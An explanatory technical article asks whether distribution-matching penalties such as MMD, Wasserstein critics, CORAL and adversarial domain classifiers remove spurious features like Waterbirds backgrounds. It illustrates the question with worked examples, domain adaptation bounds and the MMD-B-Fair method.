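# Do distribution-matching penalties remove spurious features from learned representations?

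## What is a spurious feature, and what would it mean to remove one?

A distribution-matching penalty is a term added to a machine-learning model's training loss, which training minimizes. The penalty grows when the distribution of the model's internal representations differs between two sets of data, such as X-rays from two hospitals or records of patients with and without a treatment. One reason to add it is to stop the model from relying on patterns that hold in the training data only by accident. Whether it does so depends on what it means to rely on a pattern or to remove one, and researchers use both terms in several ways.

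### Birds and backgrounds

The Waterbirds image collection illustrates nearly every term. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often over both. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a harder version whose training set has no waterbirds over land and no landbirds over water.

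The label Y is the type of bird, and the attribute Z is a recorded variable, here the background. A neural network turns a photograph X into a vector of numbers, the representation φ(X), and a final layer h turns that vector into a prediction. A group is any set of examples whose representations a researcher compares with those of another set. For instance, photographs with water backgrounds could be one group and those with land backgrounds another. A domain is a source of examples with its own distribution. If the photographs came from two websites, each website would be a domain, and the two domains could also serve as groups.

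Crossing label with attribute gives four combinations. The training set holds 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, print these four counts against the wrong combinations; the assignment here follows the 95% rule and the figure of 56 that Sagawa and colleagues give for waterbirds on land.)

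A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but whose association with the label can change in other data. The watery background is an example. The bird's shape is a stable feature, the term *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) uses for a feature that stays predictive across environments.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find no unified formal definition of a spurious feature in the field. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, they list three working definitions: a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails under distribution shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. The definition above is closest to the first.

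*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) formally defines spurious features using an ideal dataset in which every combination of label and attribute has equal weight, so cows in deserts are as common as cows in pastures. The robust features T are the least information about the input that still captures everything useful for predicting the label in that dataset. A representation T′ contains spurious features if its entropy given T is positive in the ideal dataset (H(T′ | T) > 0), which means that knowing T is not enough to determine T′.

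Li and colleagues look at predictions instead. They take pairs of examples with the same bird but different backgrounds, and pairs with the same background but different birds. Their "shortcut bias" is the average of how often predictions differ within the same-bird pairs and how often they agree within the same-background pairs. It is 1 for a classifier that relies only on the background and 0 for one that relies only on the bird. The measure is flawed because a classifier that predicts "landbird" for every photograph scores 0.5, although the background has no influence on it. Using the first rate alone avoids this problem.

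Suppose a network's representation records both the bird and the background, but the final layer gives the background zero weight. The representation contains a spurious feature by Zhou and colleagues' definition, but the classifier has no shortcut by Li and colleagues' definition.

### Why ordinary training picks up the background

The bird alone is enough to classify every photograph, yet models still use the background. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that shortcuts appear even when they don't help on the training distribution. The common explanation, that water is real evidence when a bird is small or blurred, therefore does not account for every shortcut.

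Puli and colleagues' demonstration uses a linear classifier and artificial data. The label y is +1 or −1. One input coordinate always equals y and represents the bird. Another equals 10z, where z agrees with y in 90% of training examples, and represents the background. The other 298 coordinates are noise. They trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data in which z agreed with y only 10% of the time. Accuracy reached 100% in training but stayed below 40% in testing, worse than guessing, even though one coordinate still equaled y.

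The cause is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the score for the correct answer grows. When some set of weights classifies all the training data correctly, gradient descent on this loss drifts towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin (label times score) of at least 1. This favours large inputs, because a weight of 0.1 on the background coordinate gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the bird coordinate. Training fits the exceptions, where the background points the wrong way, by memorising their noise. In d dimensions, this raises the margins of the memorised examples roughly in proportion to d but changes those of the other examples only in proportion to √d. Puli and colleagues prove that with few enough exceptions, a large enough background coordinate and enough noise dimensions, the background contributes more to the score than the bird does.

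The behavior of real networks on Waterbirds fits this account. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it classified every training photograph correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. But its test accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

How quickly a network learns each feature also matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose true label depends on two inputs jointly (their exclusive-or), while a third input predicts the label by itself most of the time. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, learns the third input first and exponentially fast, which hinders learning of the true signal. Accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut works and to 0 where it fails. The full theorem requires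 the share of exceptions to shrink as the number of inputs grows, which is a harsher condition than a fixed 5%. For a fixed share, the paper has only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the signal without forgetting the shortcut.

A network need not rely on the background. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how predictive a feature is from how available it is to the network, and starts from cases in which networks favour the less predictive of two features. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) steered training on two-part images towards one part or the other. Li and colleagues argue that training on small random batches favours the stable feature in the long run, but they assume that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist.

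There is better support for the finding that networks often learn both core and spurious features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks retain spurious features in their representations after they have learned the core feature well. Kirichenko and colleagues found the converse on Waterbirds, where a network with 73.8% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background reached 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The representation contained the information about the bird, but the final layer gave more weight to the scenery. They therefore retrained only that layer, on a small set with balanced backgrounds, and left the representation unchanged. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical images and concluded that it can improve the worst group's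 accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### The penalised objective

Distribution matching intervenes earlier, in the representation itself. In its general form, training looks for the φ and h that minimise

average of ℓ(h(φ(X)), Y) + λ · D( P(φ(X) | Z = water), P(φ(X) | Z = land) )

The first part, the task loss, is low when the predictions are correct and confident, whatever the reason they are correct. The second part is the penalty. D is a distance between two distributions, usually an integral probability metric such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or the Wasserstein-1 distance. It is low when the vectors from photographs with water backgrounds have nearly the same distribution as those from photographs with land backgrounds. The weight λ sets how much extra task loss training will accept for a given reduction in D. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally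 Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, train bird classifiers this way with squared MMD as D, after reweighting the photographs so that bird type and background are no longer correlated.

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. When λ is very large, the lowest-loss solution is a φ that maps every photograph to the same vector, which makes D zero and the classifier useless. Intermediate values are meant to make φ drop the background and keep the bird. But the penalty depends on neither the label nor the final layer. If the over-water group contains mostly waterbirds, as it does here, information about the bird also separates the two groups' vectors and so increases the penalty.

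### Four outcomes and how to test for them

A representation is *matched* when φ(X) has the same distribution in every group that the penalty compares. The test is the distance D on held-out photographs, because the penalty can overfit the training data. Makar and colleagues point out that the MMD on the training data can understate the true MMD, so they compute it on validation data and discard any model whose validation MMD differs significantly from zero.

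The background is *erased* when no probe, meaning a small classifier trained on the frozen representation, can predict it. Chance-level accuracy rules out only the kind of probe tried, since a more flexible probe can succeed where a linear one fails. The probe also needs balanced photographs, in which the type of bird doesn't predict the background. In the Waterbirds training set, a probe could predict the background with 95% accuracy from a representation that held only the type of bird.

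Probes measure what information a representation contains, which can differ greatly from the information the classifier uses. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder item of clothing in the bottom half. Each half predicted the label perfectly. The networks' predictions followed the digit alone, so their worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a logistic-regression probe recovered the clothing from the same representation with high accuracy.

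The background is *unused* when changing it alone doesn't change the prediction. Causal work calls this property counterfactual invariance when it holds exactly for every example. It is easy to test for an unused background in Waterbirds by pasting the same bird onto a different background and comparing the two predictions. When the input can't be edited this cleanly, the same-bird pairs of Li and colleagues offer a rougher substitute.

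A model is *robust* when its accuracy holds up after the association between attribute and label changes. The usual test is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute. Average accuracy can almost completely hide poor performance on a rare combination. Sagawa and colleagues' network averaged 97.3% on test photographs, with each combination weighted by its share of the training data, but scored 60.0% on the worst combination, waterbirds on land. That combination makes up about 1.2% of the training data, so getting 40% of it wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

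If the distributions of φ(X) over water and over land match exactly, nothing in φ(X) can distinguish the two groups, so the background is also erased on those photographs. Matching no longer guarantees erasure when the match is only approximate, when the groups are not the values of the attribute, or when the mix of birds changes between measurements. Matching and erasure are even less closely tied to the model's predictions, as five hypothetical bird classifiers illustrate.

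| Classifier | Matched | Erased | Unused | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ records bird and background; the final layer gives the background zero weight | no | no | yes | yes |
| φ records only the type of bird; the penalty compares water with land on the 95% training mix | no | yes | yes | yes |
| φ records only the background; the penalty compares two websites with the same mix of photographs | yes | no | no | no |
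| φ records the type of bird but mistakes a few gulls over water, and equally many ducks over land, for landbirds; all birds are balanced over backgrounds | yes | yes | no | yes |
| φ records only a photographer's watermark that usually accompanies water | no | no | yes | no |

In the second row, the distributions differ because the groups contain different birds. About 85% of the training photographs over water show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those over land, so an accurate record of the bird must differ between the groups. In the fourth row, errors are equally frequent over both backgrounds, so the distributions match, a probe cannot detect the background, and accuracy does not depend on how birds and backgrounds are paired. But moving one of those ducks from water to land still changes the answer. In the last row, the background itself has no effect, but accuracy falls in any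 collection where waterbirds no longer appear with water and the watermark that accompanies it.

The penalty directly affects only the first column. A larger λ pushes D down, but D is computed without a probe, edited photographs or any change in how birds and backgrounds are paired. Whether the other three outcomes follow depends on which groups the penalty compares, how strongly the label and the attribute are associated within those groups, and how the final layer uses the remaining information.

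## How do MMD and Wasserstein distances compare two groups?

The penalty D has to express how far apart two sets of vectors lie as a single number. An integral probability metric (IPM) builds that number from averages. Take a test function f that gives each vector a score, average the scores within each group, and subtract one average from the other. If the groups have the same distribution, the averages agree for every f. The IPM is the largest gap that any function in a chosen class F produces:

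IPM(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | E_P f − E_Q f |

Here P is the distribution of φ(X) for photographs over water, Q is the distribution for photographs over land, and E_P f is the average of f under P. The supremum, "sup", is the largest gap, or the value the gaps approach if there is no largest one.

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) shows that different classes F give different distances. If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the IPM is the total variation distance (TV). With two groups of equal size, the best possible probe has accuracy 1/2 + TV/4. However, a sample estimate of TV is useless for continuous vectors. Two finite samples almost never share a point, so some function equals 1 on every vector in the first sample and −1 on every vector in the second. The estimate is then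 2, its maximum, even when P and Q are equal.

A useful class must therefore exclude such erratic functions. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) says that F must be rich enough to detect any difference between P and Q but restrictive enough for sample estimates to converge quickly. MMD and the Wasserstein-1 distance both achieve this by limiting F to smooth functions, though they measure smoothness differently.

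### MMD as three averages

MMD starts from a kernel k(u, v), a measure of similarity between two vectors. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 when u = v and falls towards 0 as the distance between u and v grows beyond the bandwidth σ. Fixing one argument at u gives a function, written k(u, ·), that is shaped like a bump centred on u. Weighted sums of these functions, and their limits, form a space of functions with an inner product and a norm. MMD uses the functions in this space whose norm is at most 1.

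With this class, the supremum has an exact formula. The value of any function in the space at a point u is an inner product, f(u) = ⟨f, k(u, ·)⟩. Averaging over P gives E_P f = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, where μ_P is the average of the bumps centred on draws from P. The gap between the two groups is therefore ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. Among functions of norm 1, the one that points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q makes the gap largest, and the gap then equals the length of μ_P − μ_Q. Squaring that length and multiplying out gives

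MMD²(P, Q) = E k(u, u′) + E k(v, v′) − 2 E k(u, v)

where u and u′ are independent draws from P, and v and v′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarity within each group. The third is twice the average similarity between groups. When P = Q, all three averages are equal and the terms cancel.

During training, averages over a minibatch replace the expectations:

estimated MMD² = mean of k(uᵢ, uⱼ) over i ≠ j + mean of k(vᵢ, vⱼ) over i ≠ j − 2 × mean of k(uᵢ, vⱼ) over all i, j

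*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives this as the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance. It can be negative when the groups are very similar. A common alternative also counts each vector's similarity to itself, which keeps the estimate from going below zero but biases it upwards. For example, with σ = 1 and two batches of 32 numbers, both drawn from N(0,1), the biased estimate averages about 0.026, although the true value is zero.

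Because the formula is differentiable, gradient descent can reduce its value directly. Each step moves a group's vectors towards the other group's vectors and away from each other. *Learning unbiased features* (Li, Swersky and Zemel, 2014) extended the penalty to five groups by summing the squared distances between each group's average bump and the average bump of all the data.

### Wasserstein-1 and its critic

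For the Wasserstein-1 distance, F is the set of functions f with slope at most one, meaning that |f(u) − f(v)| never exceeds the distance between u and v. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, this IPM equals the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn P into Q.

If two groups have representations that are single numbers distributed as N(0,1) and N(1,1), the Wasserstein distance between them is exactly 1. Adding 1 to every point in the first group produces the second group's distribution, so the distance is at most 1. The function f(x) = x has slope 1 and its averages over the two groups differ by 1, so the distance is also at least 1.

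For two samples, Sriperumbudur and colleagues compute the distance with a linear program that has one unknown per vector and a slope constraint for each pair. Solving it at every training step would be expensive, so deep-learning methods often train a critic instead. The critic is a second, small network that computes f from φ(X). Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the critic to widen the gap between its average outputs on the two groups, while clipping its weights or penalising its gradients to limit its slope.
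2. Update φ and h to reduce the task loss plus λ times the critic's current gap.

An undertrained critic underestimates the distance because it is not yet the best test function, and a critic whose slope exceeds 1 can overestimate it.

### What each choice can miss

MMD with a linear kernel, k(u, v) = u·v, is the distance between the two groups' mean vectors. It is zero whenever the means are equal, even if the distributions differ in other ways.

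CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariances. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add this loss to the training of a deep network with d-dimensional representations:

CORAL loss = ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / 4d²

C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the two groups in the current batch, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Covariances do not depend on means, so shifting a whole group by any amount leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore cannot distinguish N(0,1) from N(1,1), which a penalty on means can, although Sun and Saenko describe their loss as more powerful than a penalty on means alone. Some later versions match both means and covariances, including the one in DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification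 in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses covariances only.

Two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics. MMD with a polynomial kernel of degree two has the same limitation. Gretton and colleagues point out that it cannot separate distributions with equal means and variances but differently heavy tails. They illustrate the advantage of a Gaussian kernel on a normal and a Laplace distribution, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The best test function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

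With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Kernels with this property are called characteristic. The Wasserstein-1 distance is also zero only if the distributions are equal, provided the supremum covers every function of slope at most one and not just those a particular critic can represent.

The choice of kernel affected accuracy when Li, Swersky and Zemel trained a network to recognise 38 people under five kinds of lighting. They used 190 training photographs, one of each person in each lighting condition, and penalised differences between lighting conditions in the second hidden layer. Test accuracy was 72% without a penalty, 78% with a linear kernel and about 82% with a Gaussian kernel. They chose the best test result for each method without a separate validation set, so these figures show the methods' limits rather than the accuracy a user could expect.

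### Why a small value does not prove erasure

The theorem about Gaussian kernels concerns a distance of exactly zero, which training never reaches. Small positive values are harder to interpret because they depend on the scale of the representation.

We can calculate MMD for the earlier example, N(0,1) and N(1,1), using a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. The difference between two independent draws from the same group has variance 2, which gives an average similarity of 1/√3 ≈ 0.5774. Between groups, the difference also has mean 1, which reduces the average similarity to 1/√3 × e^(−1/6) ≈ 0.4887. MMD² is therefore 2 × (0.5774 − 0.4887) ≈ 0.177. The best probe labels a number as group two if it exceeds 0.5, and is right 69% of the time.

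If we multiply every representation by 0.1, the best cutoff becomes 0.05 and the probe is still right 69% of the time, because rescaling destroys no information. But the Wasserstein-1 distance falls to 0.1 and MMD² falls to about 0.0097.

The table repeats the calculation for two groups with the same mean but different variances, 1 and 4.

| Groups | Linear-kernel MMD² | CORAL loss | Gaussian MMD² (σ = 1) | Wasserstein-1 | Best probe |
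|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) and N(1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0.177 | 1 | 69% |
| The same, times 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0097 | 0.1 | 69% |
| N(0,1) and N(0,4) | 0 | 2.25 | 0.094 | 0.80 | 66% |
| The same, times 0.1 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.08 | 66% |

When the vectors lie much closer together than the bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel is nearly a quadratic function of distance, and MMD² is close to the squared difference in means divided by σ². This is why the linear and Gaussian kernels give almost the same value in the second row, and why the difference in variance nearly disappears in the last row. Enlarging the representation can also lower MMD². Scaling up the first pair by a factor of ten raises the Wasserstein-1 distance to 10 but lowers MMD² to about 0.031, because most pairs of vectors are then so far apart that their similarity is close to zero.

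CORAL is the most sensitive to scale. Covariances change with the square of the scale, and the loss squares the difference between them, so shrinking the representation tenfold divides the loss by 10,000. Sun and Saenko observed that their loss was very small at the start of training, when the final layer had small random weights. On one pair of domains, they also found that the final CORAL distance was at least 100 times larger when they trained without the penalty. But shrinking every representation to just under a third of its size would alone produce a hundredfold difference, so the comparison does not show how much more similar the distributions' shapes became.

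MMD gives a lower bound on the best probe's accuracy, but no upper bound. With a Gaussian kernel, functions of norm 1 only take values between −1 and 1, so MMD cannot exceed TV, and the best probe's accuracy is at least 1/2 + MMD/4. In the example, this guarantees at least 60% before shrinking and 52% afterwards. A large MMD therefore proves that some probe can identify the group, but a probe may still be accurate when MMD is small.

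Li, Swersky and Zemel found that an MMD penalty made noise harder to detect but did not erase it. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, on handwritten digits and penalized the MMD between clean and noisy digits. A support vector machine used as a probe could still tell clean digits from noisy ones 61.1% of the time, compared with 78.6% for an ordinary autoencoder.

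Several remedies deal with scale:

- **Normalisation.** Giving every vector unit length, or dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over both groups, stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking everything.
- **An adaptive bandwidth.** A common rule sets σ to the median distance between vectors in the batch. If σ shrinks by the same factor as the representation, MMD² in the example returns to 0.177.
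- **Several bandwidths at once.** A sum or maximum over narrow and wide kernels covers differences at more than one scale.

Software packages have different defaults for these choices. PyTorch's *MaximumMeanDiscrepancy* metric uses a fixed bandwidth of 1. PyGDA, a library for domain adaptation, computes the bandwidth from the data and combines five kernels. Code from the Vector Institute uses a grid of 19 kernels and scales vectors to unit length only if the user turns that option on.

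None of these remedies is complete. A network can shrink only the direction that carries the background while the other coordinates keep the vectors long. This would barely affect unit-length scaling or the median distance. Standardising each coordinate helps if the background has its own coordinate, but not if it is a small part of many coordinates. A separate probe on held-out data is still necessary.

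### Adversarial domain classifiers

Another approach trains a probe alongside the model and trains the representation to make the probe fail. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a domain classifier learns to predict the group from φ(X). The gradient of its loss changes sign before reaching φ, so each update to φ pushes the domain classifier's loss up. The main classifier h still trains on the labels.

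The domain classifier resembles a Wasserstein critic but estimates a different quantity. The critic maximises a difference in averages with a limit on its slope, while the classifier minimises cross-entropy with no such limit. With groups of equal size, the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach is log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q. This divergence belongs to the φ-divergences, a different family from the one containing MMD and Wasserstein distances. The φ-divergences depend on the ratio of the two densities at each point (this φ is unrelated to the representation). Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only non-trivial distance in both families.

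Shrinking the representation does not change density ratios, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the example stays the same. In theory, this means rescaling cannot lower the penalty. But a real domain classifier has to learn weights ten times larger to compensate, and it may not do so quickly enough during training.

When P and Q do not overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, however far apart they are. A nearly perfect domain classifier may then provide little signal for training φ to bring the groups together. The Wasserstein-1 distance, however, still falls as the groups approach each other.

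A representation can also still contain domain information when a domain classifier fails to detect it. In *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2023) tested representations from LAFTR, an adversarial method meant to hide a sensitive attribute such as gender. New classifiers trained on the finished representations recovered the attribute with 100% accuracy, even after strong adversarial training.

### Estimating distances from batches

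The example so far has used exact distributions. A training step has only a batch of samples, and sampling noise can hide a real difference between groups.

With bandwidth σ = 1, the true MMD² between N(0,1) and N(1,1) is 0.177. If the groups were identical, the unbiased estimate from 32 examples of each would have a standard deviation of about 0.024, so the difference stands out clearly. Adding nine coordinates of pure noise, each distributed as N(0,1) in both groups, leaves the best probe's accuracy at 69% but lowers MMD² to 0.0013, slightly less than the corresponding standard deviation of 0.0015. Widening the bandwidth to √10 raises MMD² to 0.033 and the standard deviation to 0.010, which makes the difference much clearer, though still less clear than with one coordinate.

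Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the error of an MMD estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples per group, whatever the dimension, so four times as many examples halve it. Their bound for Wasserstein-1 in d > 2 dimensions shrinks only as n^(−1/d) on bounded, convex regions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many examples. But the MMD result concerns absolute error, and as the example shows, the quantity being estimated can shrink faster than the error as the dimension grows. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines the loss of statistical power in high dimensions.

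The bandwidth matters more for a penalty than for a statistical test. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a 2015 finding that once the bandwidth exceeds the median distance between observations, it no longer affects the power of a test with a Gaussian kernel. A wide bandwidth reduces both the MMD estimate and its sampling noise, which a test compares with each other. A penalty uses the raw estimate, so a wide bandwidth weakens it unless λ increases to compensate.

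Small batches cause a different problem for estimates that are biased upwards, including the biased form of MMD² and the Wasserstein-1 distance between two samples. These estimates are positive even when P = Q, so training may sacrifice some task accuracy to reduce a difference that exists only in the batch.

Overfitting adds to these problems. A flexible network can rearrange the vectors of its training examples until the two samples match, while the vectors of new photographs still form two distinct groups. Makar and colleagues use a validation check for this reason.

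### Penalising the power of a test: MMD-B-Fair

Deka and Sutherland replace the raw distance with the power of a two-sample test, which takes sampling noise into account. A two-sample test decides from samples whether two distributions differ, and its power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Their method, MMD-B-Fair, trains φ so that an MMD test has little power to tell apart two groups defined by Z, here a sensitive attribute such as gender or race.

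The usual MMD test was a poor fit for this purpose. Its threshold comes from repeatedly shuffling the two samples, which takes perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications as computing the MMD. Even then, training rarely reduced the power below about 0.5. So Deka and Sutherland turned to a block test, the design introduced in *B-tests* (2013), which splits the data into blocks and averages their separate MMD² estimates. With b blocks, the central limit theorem gives

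power ≈ G(√b · MMD² / s − t)

where s is the standard deviation of the estimate from one block, G is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and t is a fixed threshold, about 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The method uses this formula as its penalty but never actually divides the batch into blocks.

Dividing by s removes most of the effect of scale. When the representation in the running example shrinks tenfold, MMD² falls by a factor of 18. The standard deviation of its estimate for identical groups, again with 32 examples of each, falls by a factor of 28, from 0.024 to 0.0009, so the difference is no harder to detect. The method adds a small constant to its variance estimate, so extreme shrinking could still lower the estimated power. It also computes the power for Gaussian kernels at several length-scales and penalises the highest. Deka and Sutherland found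 that this kept information from remaining in the representation at a scale that a single kernel would miss.

The full objective adds two terms to the ordinary classification loss: the power to detect the sensitive attribute, which training reduces, and the power to tell the labels apart, which training increases. One version compares all examples from the two groups (marginal matching), and another compares them separately within each label (conditional matching).

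Deka and Sutherland tested both versions on three datasets in batches of 64. In the Adult dataset, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and gender is the sensitive attribute. Income and gender are strongly associated in the training data but independent in the test data, so the dataset also tests whether a method still works when the association changes. On this dataset, the conditional version combined accuracy and fairness better than four competing methods. On records of criminal defendants (COMPAS) and insurance claims (Heritage Health), where the association persists in the test data, both versions did about as well as the best competitor, sIPM, which penalises a different IPM.

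Deka and Sutherland then trained neural-network probes on the frozen representations. With enough regularisation, the probes did no better than always guessing the larger group, which gives accuracies of 50%, 66% and 76% on the three datasets. When the groups are unequal, this is weaker evidence than it appears. If 76% of people belong to one group, a representation can contain some information about every person's group without ever making the smaller group the more likely one. They therefore also ran an MMD test with a kernel trained to find remaining differences, and concluded that such tests are far more sensitive to leakage than classification accuracy is.

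The representations were also useful for other tasks. After training on Heritage Health to predict a measure of mortality risk, Deka and Sutherland reused the representations to predict five medical conditions, with no fairness penalty on the new classifiers. Across the five conditions, the conditional version averaged 69.5% accuracy and scored 92.3 out of 100 for equal treatment of age groups within each outcome. sIPM was slightly more accurate at 71.5% but scored only 74.3 for fairness. FCRL, which limits the information the representation holds about the attribute, scored 97.9 for fairness but was only 60.1% accurate.

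In another comparison on Adult, they minimised the normalised MMD instead of the test's power. The representation became perfectly fair by their measures, but its income predictions were no better than random. A likely reason is that power lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far it can outweigh the classification loss, while the normalised MMD has no such bounds.

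## Why match domains at all, and when does theory say it fails?

Many distribution-matching penalties come from research on domain adaptation. There, a model usually trains on labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled examples from a target domain, then has to classify the target examples. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter. An email provider has labelled messages from its current users but only unlabelled ones from a new user, who receives different mail. People mostly agree on what spam is, so the old labels should still help, but how much depends on how different the new user's mail is.

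### The domain adaptation bound

For problems with two labels, Ben-David and colleagues prove that every classifier in a chosen class satisfies

target error ≤ source error + domain distance + best joint error

plus a small allowance for estimating the distance from samples. The domain distance comes from pairs of classifiers. Take any two in the class and compare how often they disagree on source examples with how often they disagree on target examples. The distance is the largest difference that any pair produces. This makes it an IPM whose test functions equal 1 where two classifiers disagree and 0 elsewhere. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the class can reach.

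The proof is short. Let h be the classifier in use and h* the one with the best joint error.

1. When h is wrong on a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. By definition, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by no more than the domain distance.
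3. On a source example, h and h* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, the domain distance, and the best joint error, which is the sum of the two errors of h*.

Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate the distance. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source from target, and the more mistakes it makes, the closer the domains are. The earlier *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* applied the argument to learned representations, and the penalised objective follows from it. Training can reduce the first term, source error, using source labels, and the second, domain distance, using unlabelled examples from both domains. The penalty uses MMD, a Wasserstein distance or an adversarial domain classifier in place of the domain distance.

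The third term needs target labels, so these methods leave it out and assume it is small. That is reasonable for raw emails, because one good rule for spam probably works for everybody. But the term depends on φ, which training changes. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) compares choosing freely among representations with fixing one. Fixing one leaves fewer classifiers available, so the largest disagreement between any pair cannot rise and the best joint error cannot fall. Training can therefore lower the second term while the third grows, and the growth cannot be detected from the available data.

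### Perfect alignment, complete failure

A φ that maps every input to the same vector matches any two domains, but its high source error reveals the failure. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an example that matches the domains and has zero source error but still fails on the target domain.

Source inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are drawn uniformly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies every input in both domains correctly, so the best joint error starts at zero.

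Now let φ add 1 to every negative number and subtract 1 from every positive one. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, and any distance between their distributions is exactly zero. But the labels conflict:

| Domain | Input | φ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Source | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The final layer receives only φ, so it must predict the same label for both inputs that φ maps to 0.2, and it will be wrong in one domain. The same is true at every other point, so source error and target error sum to 1 for any final layer. The rule "label 1 above 1/2", which is perfect on the source, is wrong on every target example. The bound still holds, but the best joint error has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound no longer rules out any target error.

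A small change to φ would have avoided the failure. If φ subtracts each target input from 2, the target is again uniform between 0 and 1, but its label is now 1 above 1/2, so the source rule is right on every target example. Both versions of φ have zero source error and zero distance between the domains, so choosing the right one requires target labels.

Johansson and colleagues give a similar example that contains a spurious feature. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The second coordinate could stand for the bird, and the first for a background whose pairing with the bird reverses. Each coordinate on its own is uniform in both domains, so a φ that keeps only the first is perfectly matched, yet it predicts every source label correctly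 and every target label wrongly. A φ that keeps only the second is equally well matched and always right. Keeping both incurs a penalty, because the two domains then occupy different quadrants. The penalty therefore encourages training to drop one coordinate, but it is the same whichever one is dropped.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a feature label-flipping when its correlation with the label has opposite signs in the source and target domains. They know of no practical way to check whether marginal matching has found the truly invariant features.

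### When label rates differ

In both examples, each label makes up half of each domain, and a good matched representation exists. When the label rates differ between domains, no representation φ can be both exactly matched and accurate in both domains.

Suppose label 1 has frequency 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target. If the representations have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any final layer predicts label 1 at the same rate r in both. The error rate in each domain is at least the difference between r and the true frequency of label 1, which is |r − 0.5| in the source and |r − 0.9| in the target. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.4 for any r. If the source error is zero, r is 0.5 and the target error is at least 0.4.

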